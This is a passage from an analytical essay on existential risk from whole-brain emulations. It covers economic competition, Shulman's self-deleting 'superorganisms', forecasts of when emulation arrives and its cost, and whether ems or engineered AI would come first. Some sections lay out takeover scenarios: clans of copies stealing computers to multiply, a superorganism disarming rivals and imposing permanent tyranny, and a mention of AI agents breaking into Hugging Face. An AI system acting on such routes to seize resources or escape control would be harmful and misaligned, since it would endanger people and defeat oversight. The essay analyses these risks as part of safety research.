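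Hanson expects most humans to avoid this. In *The Age of Em*, they live comfortably on the margins of em society. In an older Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan quotes Hanson's view that the small fraction of future people who aren't robots might keep a high standard of living, while most of our descendants live near subsistence. *Superintelligence 18*, a set of reading-group notes on Nick Bostrom's book, attributes a similar view to Bostrom, that humans would do well if they had some investments, kept most of their property safe from theft and trickery, and didn't have too many children.

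Taxes could help those who own nothing. In 1994 Hanson recommended accepting brain emulations (ems), or at worst taxing them, because total wealth would rise. If the economy doubled every month for a year, a tax of about 0.025% would then raise as much as the entire world economy produced before the ems arrived.

Falling wages alone are therefore unlikely to cause extinction. For that to happen, every human would have to lose all their property, governments would have to stop supporting people, and every em would have to care too little to help, despite remembering being human. Mass starvation during a badly managed transition is much easier to imagine. But the argument against extinction depends on law and property surviving the transition, and war, theft or a slow change in what ems care about could each undermine them.

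### Superorganisms

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argues that competition would favour ems who accept deletion for the sake of a group. He calls such a group a superorganism and explains why it would be more productive than the same number of individuals.

People work well for a few hours, then get tired, bored or distracted. A superorganism could save an em's state regularly, find the moment when she was working best, and start a fresh copy from that moment for every short job. It would then delete the copy to free the computer for another. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour or so. For a longer project, an em could first study the background, and the superorganism could then save her again and use copies for each part. An em who cared mainly about her own survival would try to escape,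 since most of her copies would live for less than an hour.

Deletion also makes experiments on minds practical. Thousands or millions of copies of one em could each try a different way of learning a subject. The group would keep the best performer as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. It could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs or brain surgery. Shulman expects most alterations to damage the mind, but the group could copy any that worked.

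Some people might accept these terms. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys your body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that you would survive, and slightly fewer thought you would die. Someone who thinks survival depends on psychological similarity might see being deleted and replaced by a copy from the night before as no worse than forgetting a drunken evening. Others might care more about a cause than about themselves, like a soldier willing to die for her country. Shulman says such a soldier might be willing to die a hundred million times, provided other copies could take up her life.

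Once pay has fallen to the cost of running an em, even a small advantage can decide who survives. If an ordinary em earns $1 an hour and her computer costs $1 an hour, she can just afford to exist. A superorganism whose copies earn $1.10 can offer $1.05 for the same computer, and she can't match it. A country could ban superorganisms to prevent this, but Shulman thinks it would then fall behind countries that allowed them. In an economy that doubles in weeks, a country that fell behind for a year could lose the ability to defend itself.

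A large group of copies would also need to trust one another. Shulman suggests that the group test a saved em exhaustively before copying her, put her through staged situations, such as an apparent chance to steal, and examine her software directly. Every copy starts in the state that passed, so one round of testing covers them all. The copies would begin to differ as they gained experience, so the group would delete each one after a short period of work and replace it with a fresh copy. A government could use the same method to staff an army, a civil service and a police force with people who never change their minds. It could also assign one official to watch each resident.

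Shulman gives the example of a conflict between two countries, one populated by superorganisms and the other by people who each care about their own survival. Whichever country strikes first can destroy the other, but retaliation will kill 90% of the attacker's population. The individuals won't attack, because each faces a 90% chance of death. The superorganisms would lose 90% of their copies but could restart them from saved files once they had new computers. If their hardware doubled every three weeks, they would be back to full strength in about ten weeks. The threat of retaliation, which deters nuclear powers today, might therefore not deter them.

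The humans in both countries have no saved files, so a war in which the ems lose ten weeks of production could kill all of those humans. For humanity to die out, the fighting or its after-effects would have to reach everyone else too, or the winner would have to kill or abandon the survivors. The example also assumes that the attacker's saved files and some of its factories survive the retaliation. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* notes that *The Age of Em* crowds ems into a few giant cities, where a few big bombs could destroy all of them. Ems living that way would have good reason to fear a war, however little each copy minded dying.

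Shulman pays more attention to the risk of a world government with bad values. A superorganism with a large lead could disarm everyone else and impose a permanent tyranny, which would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation* raises the same danger, since ems needn't age or die and their rulers' values could last as long as the ems do.

But copies that stay loyal could also prevent catastrophes. Two countries that distrust each other could form joint inspection teams from copies of each side's most trusted em. The countries could limit the inspectors to public messages too short to hide a code, and could reset the inspectors regularly so that none of them took military secrets home. Such teams could enforce a ban on dangerous weapons or on reckless changes to em minds. Shulman concluded that superorganisms would raise the risk of a bad world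 government and reduce the risk from uncontrolled competition. He gave no probability for either, so we can't tell from his paper whether the total risk would go up or down.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson doubted that sharing values on such a large scale would be worth the effort. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he points out that successful organisms and organisations usually share values closely in small groups and much less in large ones. The parts of one brain have more closely matched aims than the members of a family, and a firm is more united than a nation. If loyalty were easy to extend to larger groups, he would expect evolution or human competition to have extended it further.

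Hanson gives several reasons why coordination among emulations might stay difficult. A mind's values may be mixed up with its skills and habits, whereas Shulman seemed to him to picture them as a small file that a large mind can easily store and copy. If they are mixed up, an emulation that adapts to a new job also comes to want slightly different things, and finding and removing those differences could take a lot of effort. Even people who want exactly the same thing can coordinate badly.

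Resetting the copies can also make a group less competitive. Suppose one copy becomes an expert on shipping contracts and another on patents. There may be no way to merge what they have learned into a single mind. If not, a group that uses one template for everything must choose an em who is fairly good at both jobs, and she will lose business to specialists. Hanson adds that evolution and culture have already pushed humans strongly toward loyalty to their teams. Pushing loyalty further might make ems less mentally agile.

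Hanson also thought that property, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains Shulman describes. An em could agree before making a copy that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay for its computer. Farmers have lived under roughly similar terms for most of history, since those who couldn't get enough food from their land starved. An em society would need police and courts anyway, to stop ems from stealing and enslaving each other's copies, and applying the same laws within a clan would cost little more. Hanson accepted that em organisations might be somewhat larger than ours, but saw no reason for one to grow until it covers the world.

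How well Shulman's case withstands Hanson's objection depends largely on how many copies of one template an employer can use. If a million copies do nearly the same job, the group can spend a lot on testing and still pay little per copy. If each copy has to become a different kind of specialist, the group must test each one separately. Hanson's objection is strong for an ordinary economy, which has a huge variety of jobs. It is weaker for armies and police forces, because they have always trained large numbers of people to do the same thing and because no court can enforce a contract between two countries at war. Hanson grants that coordination may bring huge gains in war, but he doubts that achieving them requires shared values.

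Predictions about what ems would be like give conflicting evidence on whether they'd start wars. Oesterheld notes that most ems in Hanson's book are at a peak working age of 40 to 50 or more, and that people of 50 tend to support war less than younger people do. But Hanson also expects poorer ems to return to the values of farming societies, which were more comfortable with war and discipline. Oesterheld says that arguments of this kind should shift a probability by single percentage points at most. In his reply, Hanson doesn't give a figure for the danger either.

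### Can anyone stop ems stealing computers?

Both Hanson's picture of em society and the comfort of its human shareholders depend on enforceable property rights. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) think the most important kind of property is computing power. They expect emulation to be comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing power, and more likely to destabilise world politics if it is easy to steal.

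A hacker who is a brain emulation could use a stolen computer to run another copy of himself, who could then help steal more. Suppose a gang of 100 such copies captures enough computing power each week to increase its numbers by 50%, while defenders recover 20% of what it holds. The gang grows by 30% a week and reaches a million copies in about 35 weeks. If defenders recover 60% instead, it shrinks by 10% a week and disappears within a year. A moderate change in the balance between attack and defence can therefore determine whether the gang dies out or grows to the size of an army. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon mentions two ways a single clan of copies might take over: hacking and economic competition.

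Hanson warned in 1994 that if pirates stole even one copy of an emulation, they might make millions of illegal copies and torture them into working as slaves in hidden places around the world. He thought fear of this might make emulations prefer physical bodies, with skulls rigged to self-destruct if anyone broke in.

Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. In Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), if computing power is the last thing researchers are waiting for, a million dollars' worth will run at most one emulation when the technology arrives, and perhaps only a thousandth of one. A thief would then need to capture a whole data centre to run a few copies, and its owners would notice. If computers were already cheap and powerful when emulation arrived (a hardware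 overhang), the thief could run many copies on machines that nobody was watching closely.

They make a weaker case for scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. Researchers could then collect scans of many people while working out how to turn a scan into a running mind, so they could start with a large population of ems drawn from many people. If scanning came last, the first person scanned might become the template for most of the em workforce, and a single clan would be much more likely to dominate the rest.

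However, if understanding comes last, Sandberg's model suggests that the breakthrough may be sudden, perhaps after years in which everyone had decided that the field was making no progress. If hardware comes last, there would be much more warning, because researchers would first emulate the brains of smaller animals and could see roughly when human brains would follow. So the order that leads to the most varied population of ems may also take governments by surprise. Eckersley and Sandberg acknowledge that their prediction about scanning depends on the scenario.

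Whether researchers should publish their software also depends on security. Eckersley and Sandberg think openness makes emulation safer if the computers that run ems are secure, because many groups could then run ems and no company or army would monopolise the technology. But if computers are hopelessly insecure, thieves could use the published software to run ems on stolen machines. They tentatively favour open research because they see some reason to think computers could be made secure.

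Secure computing that is possible in principle may not be used in practice. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015) records Eckersley's view that engineers could build computers that keep data encrypted at every stage, but that nobody did so because such machines were less convenient. Cloud companies often encrypted data on its way to their servers and then processed it unencrypted. The break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents in July 2026 is a more recent reason for pessimism about ordinary security. However, a society of ems would have far more to lose from theft than cloud customers do, and would presumably spend more to prevent it.

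Much more would have to happen for unstable world politics to lead to extinction. The thieves would have to use their stolen computers to take control of weapons, power stations or food supplies, and then either want humanity gone or start a war that nobody survived. In their conclusions, Eckersley and Sandberg compare safer and more dangerous conditions but don't give a probability of catastrophe.

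### What competition might remove

Em society could also lose what makes the future worth having even if it avoided war and theft. Shulman summarises Bostrom's essay *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) as arguing that unrestrained competition among ems could largely remove happiness, humour and conscious experience from the future.

Evolution already shapes human values, but slowly, because a human generation takes decades. Ems could copy themselves as fast as factories could build computers. Suppose 1% of ems are workaholics who spend everything they earn on new copies and double their numbers every month, while the other 99% take some time off and multiply by only 1.8 each month. After 87 months, just over seven years, the workaholics make up 99% of the population. If each month were a human generation of 25 years, the same change would take more than two thousand years.

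The loss might begin with the choice of whom to scan. In a 2016 Econlib review of *The Age of Em*, Caplan asked why employers wouldn't mostly copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics who have little personal life and serve their employers without complaint. He thought this made most of Hanson's detailed picture of em life roughly the opposite of what would happen. Docile ems would be less likely to seize power for themselves, but they would be ideal for helping someone else seize it.

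Most readers would still recognise the ems Hanson himself predicts as people, but by Oesterheld's account they value hard work, self-sacrifice and religion more than people in rich countries do now, and care less about pleasure, travel, art and music. They rarely have children, and many identify so closely with their jobs that they exist only to do them. Hanson expects them to suffer little, because they can control their virtual surroundings and even their own brains.

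Further competition might change that. Salamon describes a world in which engineers can produce job skills without the other parts of a mind that now come with them. A firm might discover that its accountants work 2% faster without a sense of humour. If pay barely covered running costs, its competitors would have to copy the change or go out of business. Shulman thinks the same pressure could force firms to adopt alterations that risk causing insanity or that change what an em wants. After enough alterations, earlier generations might see nothing of value in the minds that remain. If those minds then spread into space, the winners could be colonists who used almost everything they found to travel faster, leaving little for lives worth living.

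Preventing this may require an authority strong enough to limit competition everywhere, since any country that slowed down alone would lose ground. Shulman thought that ems would probably try to create such an authority if they could, but that competition might change their values before they succeeded.

Humans could die out along the way if competition also removed the ems' concern for them. A group of ems that covered the world's farmland with computers might grow slightly faster than one that left it alone. To do this, the ems would have to stop caring about humans and stop respecting their property. Neither Shulman nor Salamon says how likely that is. A gradual loss of values could easily happen without human extinction, with a few million wealthy humans living on in comfort.

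Hanson is much less troubled by descendants who want different things. In 1994 he expected evolution to produce ems who valued life even when it was hard or short. He also argued that we love comfort, leisure and friendship because that love helped our ancestors to multiply. If the same process gave us our values, the ems' values aren't obviously worthless. There could also be an enormous number of ems, each of whom thinks its life worth living. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) take seriously the possibility that mass-produced digital minds would have much stronger claims to resources than we do. If so, a future in which they own nearly everything might be good.

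This argument is more convincing when applied to overworked lawyers than to minds that feel no happiness. Evolution produced our love of friendship, but that doesn't make everything else it produces equally good, and a very large population adds no value if nobody in it enjoys being alive.

### How values change the estimate

People's estimates of existential risk can differ greatly if they disagree about which of these futures are worth having. Suppose Clara, David and Esther agree that an emulation transition, if it happens, will lead to one of four permanent outcomes. The probabilities in this example are invented.

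| How the transition ends | Chance | Who calls it a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity dies out or lives under a permanent tyranny | 3% | Clara, David and Esther |
| Efficient minds without happiness or humour replace minds like ours | 27% | David and Esther |
| Recognisably human ems work nearly all the time for very low pay, and the remaining humans live on their investments | 40% | Esther |
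| A future most people today would welcome | 30% | Nobody |

Clara's estimate of existential risk is 3%, David's is 30% and Esther's is 70%. The tenfold gap between Clara and David comes entirely from the second row. They already agree about wages, wars and computer security, so new evidence on those subjects would not close the gap. Two-thirds of people who shared Esther's predictions might reject her estimate after reading a description of Hanson's ems.

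Some of the disagreement is about facts that nobody knows how to check. Hanson wrote in 1994 that an em must act as if it feels, because it must act like the original brain, and that many people would therefore believe it does feel. But acting that way doesn't prove that it feels. If ems turned out to have no experiences, the third row would describe a busy world with almost nobody to benefit from it. Clara would then have to add that row to her total, raising her estimate from 3% to at least 43%, even though every em still behaved exactly as she had predicted.

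## How likely are brain emulations to arrive, and to arrive before other advanced AI?

The dangers of an emulation transition will arise only if researchers learn to emulate a human brain. Even then, if engineered AI can already do every job more cheaply, firms will have no reason to use emulated workers.

An emulation requires a scan, a working model of neurons, and enough computing power. The scan has to record how the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons connect, through about 170 trillion junctions called synapses, and how strong each connection is. The model supplies the rules for how a neuron responds to its inputs and changes with experience, which a wiring diagram doesn't include. The computer then has to apply those rules across the whole brain thousands of times a second.

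### The latest of three dates

Sandberg turned these requirements into a forecast in 2014. His Monte Carlo model draws the uncertain quantities at random, works out an arrival date, and repeats this 100,000 times. Each run has six steps:

1. Draw the level of detail an emulation needs. The draws centre on the detailed electrical behaviour of neurons, but some runs need more detail and some need less. This sets the computing power required.
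2. Draw a budget for the computer, between $1 million and $1 billion.
3. Draw a future for computer prices, by fitting an S-shaped curve to a random sample of past prices, so that progress eventually levels off. The hardware date is the year in which the budget buys enough computing power.
4. Draw a year, within the next 30, in which serious work on scanning whole brains begins. Then draw how long the scanning work takes, typically around ten years.
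5. Starting from the same year, draw how long neuroscientists take to turn a scan into a running model. Sandberg thought this the hardest part to estimate, so he gave it a very wide spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years.
6. Take the latest of the three dates:

T(emulation) = max(T(hardware), T(scanning), T(neuroscience))

If the hardware is ready in 2041, scanning in 2038 and the neuroscience in 2063, the first emulation arrives in 2063. An early arrival is unlikely because all three must be ready. If each independently had a 50% chance of being ready by 2050, the chance that all three were ready would be only 12.5%.

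Sandberg's median arrival date for brain emulation was 2064. Half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4% came before 2040. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

All these dates apply only if emulation arrives. In 20% of the model's runs, computers never became good enough, so the overall chance of an emulation by 2064 is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. The model also assumes that neuroscientists can eventually make sense of a scan. If there is a one in four chance that they never will, the 40% falls to 30%.

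Sandberg wrote that readers should take his predictions with "a great deal of salt", because the inputs are largely "the author's own guesses". In an appendix, he changed one input by using an older set of data on computer prices. The median arrival date moved only to 2059, but the chance of arrival before 2040 rose from 2.4% to 10%. Neuroscience became the most common bottleneck, at 51% of scenarios compared with 32% for hardware. In 51% of the runs, computers never became good enough.

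Sandberg's estimates are also twelve years old. He took serious work to start when small exploratory scans give way to an industrial effort aimed at a whole brain, and nobody has begun such an effort for a human brain. If the starting year is now equally likely to fall anywhere from 2026 to 2044, its average is 2035 instead of 2029. That moves the scanning and neuroscience dates about six years later but leaves the hardware dates unchanged.

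### Why a late arrival could be a sudden one

The hardware overhang grows while the scan or the neuroscience is missing, because computers keep getting cheaper. Suppose the hardware for one emulation costs $1 million in 2040 and the price halves every two years. If the scan and the neuroscience are ready in 2040, a company with a billion dollars can run 1,000 emulations, and their numbers grow as computers get cheaper. If the neuroscience takes until 2060, the price will have halved ten times, to just under $1,000. The company could then run about a million emulations for the same billion dollars as soon as the first one works.

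In the first case, the world has twenty years' warning. In the second, employers could replace a large workforce about as fast as they can copy files.

Sandberg thought an emulation would become roughly competitive with a human worker once a million dollars was enough to run one. In his model, if scanning or neuroscience is the last requirement to be met, a million dollars is often enough to run anything up to 1,000 emulations when the technology arrives, and in some simulations it is enough to run billions. Those extreme results occur only if the brain turns out to be surprisingly simple to emulate and the breakthrough comes very late. Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take them.

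Limited electricity might slow the transition to brain emulations. In most of Sandberg's scenarios, the first emulation uses far more energy than a living brain, and in a few it would need more than the world's electricity supply. This mainly limits emulations that arrive early, on expensive hardware. Later emulations would run on much more efficient machines, which makes the hardware overhang worse.

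### How far brain research has got

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) is the fullest recent survey of the field. It distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the processes inside a brain, from a simulation, which matches the brain's outputs without reproducing those processes. A language model trained on somebody's diary is a simulation. Asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

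| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped down to synapses | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | About ten whole nervous systems | About half |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Whole brains | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About a million |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the brain | Tiny samples, in hospital patients |

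Even in the cubic millimetre of human brain tissue that has been mapped, people have fully corrected the computer's tracing of only 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons.

Mapping a brain costs about 165 times less per neuron than it did forty years ago. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost at $16,500 per neuron for the first worm, finished in 1986, and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, calculates that mapping one for a billion dollars would require a cost of about one cent per neuron, which is another ten-thousandfold reduction.

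Recent progress has been faster than that record suggests. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that a complete map of a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and that human proofreading alone would cost $7–21 billion. Schons, who led the 2025 survey, now thinks it could be done in about five years for $100 million. Chemists can swell brain tissue to twenty times its size, so ordinary light microscopes can pick out synapses. Protein labels can give each neuron its own colour. Google software reduces human proofreading about eightyfold. Nobody has yet combined these methods on a whole mouse brain, so the $100 million is a projection.

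Recording what neurons do is harder than mapping them. Researchers can spend years imaging a dead brain, but recordings have to come from a living one, and light doesn't travel far through tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a mammal's brain will remain infeasible for the foreseeable future. They suggest learning from small animals how a neuron's structure and chemistry predict its behaviour, then using those rules to predict what can't be recorded in larger animals, but nobody knows whether this will work.

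If learning how to turn a brain map into a working emulation takes decades, or never happens, researchers could have a complete map of a human brain and computers able to run it long before they can emulate it. That would produce a hardware overhang. In Sandberg's model, hardware is the most common bottleneck, but *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a short companion to the survey, names a shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier and explicitly rules out hardware.

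Schons gives dates he calls optimistic, which assume that researchers first emulate a brain of under a million neurons. He thinks that step could take three to eight years. A convincing mouse emulation might then arrive in the 2030s at a cost of about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He adds that the costs could easily be ten times higher and the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years. His range therefore runs from the late 2040s to about 2100, which includes Sandberg's 2064.

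These dates are for brain models that fall short of an em. Schons expects the first ones to combine data from many brains, so they would be generic, with nobody's memories or personality. The economic argument in the last section depended on copying a particular person who already knew her job. A generic brain would first have to learn the job, and current models barely learn.

### Did somebody upload a fly in 2026?

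In March 2026 Michael Andregg, head of the American start-up Eon Systems, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." According to Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d'une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026), he claimed 91% behavioural accuracy and said he thought the fly was conscious in a limited way. Eon had taken a published map of a fly's brain, applied a simple model of how neurons fire, and connected the result to a fly body in a physics simulator. The emulation had over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

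Two days after Andregg's announcement, Eon Systems made a more modest claim in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), calling the fly "still very much a work-in-progress" and a first step towards showing how a brain model could control a body. The company also credited other laboratories with the map and brain models it had built on. Phonandroid quotes two neuroscientists, Shahab Bakhtiari in Montreal and Alexander Bates at Harvard, who thought Eon had published far too little to support such a large claim as the one Andregg had announced.

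The brain model came from work published in 2024. As Schons describes it, researchers fed artificial sugar signals into the model's taste neurons and let the activity spread along the mapped connections. The firing patterns were reasonably close to recordings from real flies, and the model reproduced feeding and grooming. But the researchers switched off most of the virtual brain so that it wouldn't interfere, and the model couldn't fly, learn or court a mate. *Notable progress has been made in whole brain emulation* says the model also lacked a body, which Eon added.

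More fly demonstrations followed in September, after the release of a map covering a male fly's brain and central nervous system. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports that the map contains over 166,000 neurons and that programmers soon used it to play video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) examines how these demonstrations worked and writes, "We have not uploaded flies." Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find didn't run all the way from sensation to movement. The simulated fly that seemed to play a rhythm game had been trained on a single song and made little use of visual input.

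A brain map may also leave out much of what controls an animal. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* covers a map, published in *Nature* in June 2026, of how the fly's nervous system interacts with the rest of its body. Local circuits seem to provide much of the coordination, with less central control than researchers had assumed.

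Schons says an emulation needs an accurate wiring diagram, realistic neural activity, some of the brain's other cells and its hormones, and connections that change with experience. He says no existing model has all of these, and nothing in the 2026 demonstrations contradicts him.

Sceptics often point out that there is still no faithful emulation of the roundworm C. elegans, which has only 302 neurons and whose wiring diagram researchers have had for forty years. Schons blames a lack of data. A crawling worm twists so fast that microscopes can follow fewer than a third of its neurons, so modellers can't tell how each one behaves. This is a fair explanation, and a good worm emulation may be close. But it also confirms that a wiring diagram isn't enough to emulate a brain, and researchers will have good wiring diagrams of human brains long before they have good recordings of neural activity.

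The number of neurons in a simulation is a poor measure of progress toward brain emulation. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips. The simulation ran at 1/120 of normal speed, so about five minutes of brain activity took ten hours to compute. It was a useful test of the computer but revealed very little about any real brain, because the team had to guess most of the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show individual cells, and gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth of the synapses it should have.

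### What one emulation would cost

The most detailed recent argument that emulations will come too late to matter is a 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. Its author is almost certainly Damon Binder. PulseAugur, a news aggregator, attributes it to the LessWrong user djbinder. A profile under that name on another forum describes a physics PhD who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and then on biosecurity at Open Philanthropy, which matches the staff page *Damon Binder* at Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy's new name). He says the ideas are his own, but he used the AI model Claude extensively for calculations and writing, and Claude wrote most of the appendices.

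Binder's central estimate is that one emulation running at human speed would need about 20,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of AI computing power. At $2 an hour per chip, that comes to $40,000 an hour. His range is 10,000 to 40,000 chips, or $20,000 to $80,000 an hour.

The main problem in running a brain emulation is memory, because the computer has to store the state of every synapse and a single chip can hold only a tiny part of that data. The chips must also exchange results after every ten-thousandth of a second of simulated brain time, which limits the emulation's speed. Binder thinks an emulation could run at up to about five times human speed, well below what people usually imagine for software minds.

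A skilled professional costs about $200 an hour. Even if the emulation ran at five times human speed, the equivalent of an hour of human work would cost $8,000, or forty times as much. The lawyers in the last section cost $10,000 a year to run, but an emulation at Binder's price would cost about $350 million a year. By his count, all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations. An economy dominated by emulations would need many millions of them.

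Most of the reasoning behind the 20,000-chip estimate is in the appendices, so the estimate deserves some caution. It assumes that programmers can save memory by deleting the weakest synapses, which nobody has tested in a realistic brain simulation. Without that saving, the estimate is 40,000 chips. The true cost could also be much lower. Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that about 10^15 operations per second might be enough to match what the brain does. Fifteen H100s can do that for $30 an hour, which is less than most lawyers charge. Engineers might reach that cost by training a smaller neural network to imitate the full emulation, but Binder doubts that such a copy would stay true to the person for months or years.

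At roughly $25,000 a chip, the hardware for one emulation would cost about $500 million on his figures, which is within the budgets in Sandberg's model. The richest project in that model could perhaps buy the computer today, but it would still lack the scan and the neuroscience. If the price then halved every two years until 2064, and the first emulation worked that year, a million dollars would buy the hardware for about 1,000 emulations. Today's high price therefore makes an emulation economy unlikely soon, but a sudden one remains possible later.

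### How soon after human-level AI?

Binder thinks the hardest scientific problem is learning how synapses change over hours and days. Most existing models keep the connections fixed, so they might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but couldn't form a new memory. Researchers can't easily observe these changes, because the methods that show a synapse in enough detail destroy the tissue. Small errors in the rules for these changes could matter a great deal, since antidepressants, poor sleep and minor genetic differences all affect how people learn and feel. An emulation with such errors might resemble the original person after years on a strong drug.

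Very capable AI could do much of the thinking, but it would still have to wait for chemistry and biology. Binder breaks the work down as follows, starting from the arrival of human-level AI:

| Step | Time | Why AI can't skip it |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the rules by which neurons respond and change | 3–12 months | Laboratory-grown neurons take 1–3 months to mature |
| Scan and emulate a mouse, then correct mistakes | 2–4 months | Each attempt needs a real brain and a check against real behaviour |
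| Scan a human brain | 2–4 months | Workers or robots must preserve, slice, stain and image the tissue |

These steps mostly have to happen in order, so they take 7 to 20 months in total. Binder thinks about six months might be enough if everything worked the first time and somebody spent around $10 billion on equipment, but he says it could easily take more than a year. A cautious team might want to test the method on monkeys first, since the scan kills the person and nobody can repeat it if it missed something important. Scanning one human brain within a year would take about 16,000 microscopes of a kind that doesn't yet exist at the necessary resolution.

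Schons is also sceptical that AI can speed everything up, because brain research has dozens of interdependent steps, most of which involve physical tissue. Neither he nor Binder has a precedent to draw on for research done by AI systems as capable as people, so a year could be too long or much too short.

### Which comes first?

Carl Shulman reported in 2010 that Robin Hanson expected 80% of AI to be emulations. Whether that estimate still makes sense depends at least as much on when engineered AI arrives as on how fast brain research advances.

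The table combines Sandberg's dates with three views of engineered AI. The first comes from AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (September 2019), in which Hanson put human-level AI at least a century away, perhaps several. The second comes from the AI researchers who, in December 2024, gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The third comes from Binder, who expects such AI within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10. The percentages in the last three columns are invented to fit each view.

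| When emulation arrives | Chance, if it ever does (Sandberg) | AI still missing: Hanson, 2019 | AI still missing: researchers, 2024 | AI still missing: Binder, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2040 | 2.4% | 95% | 55% | 25% |
| 2040–2053 | 22.6% | 95% | 40% | 8% |
| 2053–2064 | 25% | 90% | 25% | 4% |
| 2064–2080 | 25% | 85% | 15% | 2% |
| After 2080 | 25% | 70% | 10% | 1% |
| **Emulation comes first** | | **85%** | **23%** | **4%** |

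We calculate the bottom row by multiplying Sandberg's chance that emulation arrives in each period by the chance that engineered AI has not yet arrived, then adding the results. If we also count the 20% of Sandberg's runs in which emulation never arrives, the totals fall to 68%, 18% and 3%.

The brain research is the same in all three columns, so a figure like Hanson's 80% follows almost automatically from the belief that engineered AI is very far off, without any special optimism about scanning. That belief now looks weaker. In 2019 Hanson saw no sign that the current AI boom differed from earlier ones, and he may well have changed his mind since then. Engineered AI has since started doing paid work in programming and research, while no emulation of any animal does anything useful.

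A reasonable estimate now falls between the last two columns, at perhaps 3% to 20%, and probably in the lower half of that range. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, an answer on an AI safety FAQ site, likewise reports that researchers tend to expect engineered AI first.

The calculation wrongly treats the two arrival dates as independent. Both technologies need cheap computing power, so if chips stopped improving, both would probably arrive late. AI just short of human level might speed up brain research, which would bring emulation's arrival closer to that of engineered AI but not necessarily ahead of it. Funding also affects which comes first. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, while companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI. Binder accepts that funding on that scale would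 bring emulation forward, but doesn't expect anyone to provide it before human-level AI arrives.

An emulation could also arrive much sooner than Sandberg estimated and still come after human-level engineered AI. If that AI arrived in 2034 and somebody then paid for the work in Binder's table, the first emulation might run in 2036, almost thirty years before Sandberg's median. But the 20,000 chips it needed could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. Employers would have little reason to choose the emulation unless the job required a human mind or the law barred engineered AI from it. For emulations to take over the economy as Hanson described, engineered AI would have to stall for decades, or governments would have to hold it back while allowing brain research.

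## Would it be safer for emulations or engineered AI to come first?

Some people want to develop emulation sooner because they think emulated humans would handle the arrival of more powerful AI better than we would. Salamon's *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* mentions an informal poll at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, in which the vast majority of workshop participants thought emulation would allow a safer route to AGI. The idea still has supporters. Foresight Institute's *Advancing safe AI neurotech BCI and WBE for AI alignment* presents emulation as a way to learn enough about human nature to give AI the right goals.

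### Two transitions instead of one

An emulation economy probably wouldn't last. In her talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon pointed out that if human researchers can design AGI, emulated researchers can design it faster. Unless they somehow stopped AI research for good, they would build engineered AI, and the world would face the risks of both technologies.

Let e be the risk of existential catastrophe from the emulation transition, including the wars, thefts of computers and loyal superorganisms described earlier. Let b be the later risk from engineered AI in a world that has come through the emulation transition, and a the risk from engineered AI if it comes first. Then

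risk if emulations come first = e + (1 − e) × b

risk if engineered AI comes first = a

The factor (1 − e) appears because engineered AI can only ruin a world that emulations haven't already ruined. The second line has no term for emulations, on the assumption that an AI that turned out well could manage their arrival safely. Emulations first is the safer order only if

b < (a − e) / (1 − e)

Suppose, for illustration, that a is 10% and e is 5%. Out of 1,000 worlds where engineered AI comes first, 100 end in catastrophe. Out of 1,000 worlds where emulations come first, 50 end in catastrophe during the emulation transition and 950 go on to build engineered AI. Emulations coming first is safer overall only if fewer than 50 of those 950 worlds then end in catastrophe, so b must be below about 5.3%. Emulations would therefore have to cut the risk from engineered AI nearly in half to offset the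 risk of their own transition.

The table repeats the calculation for other invented values.

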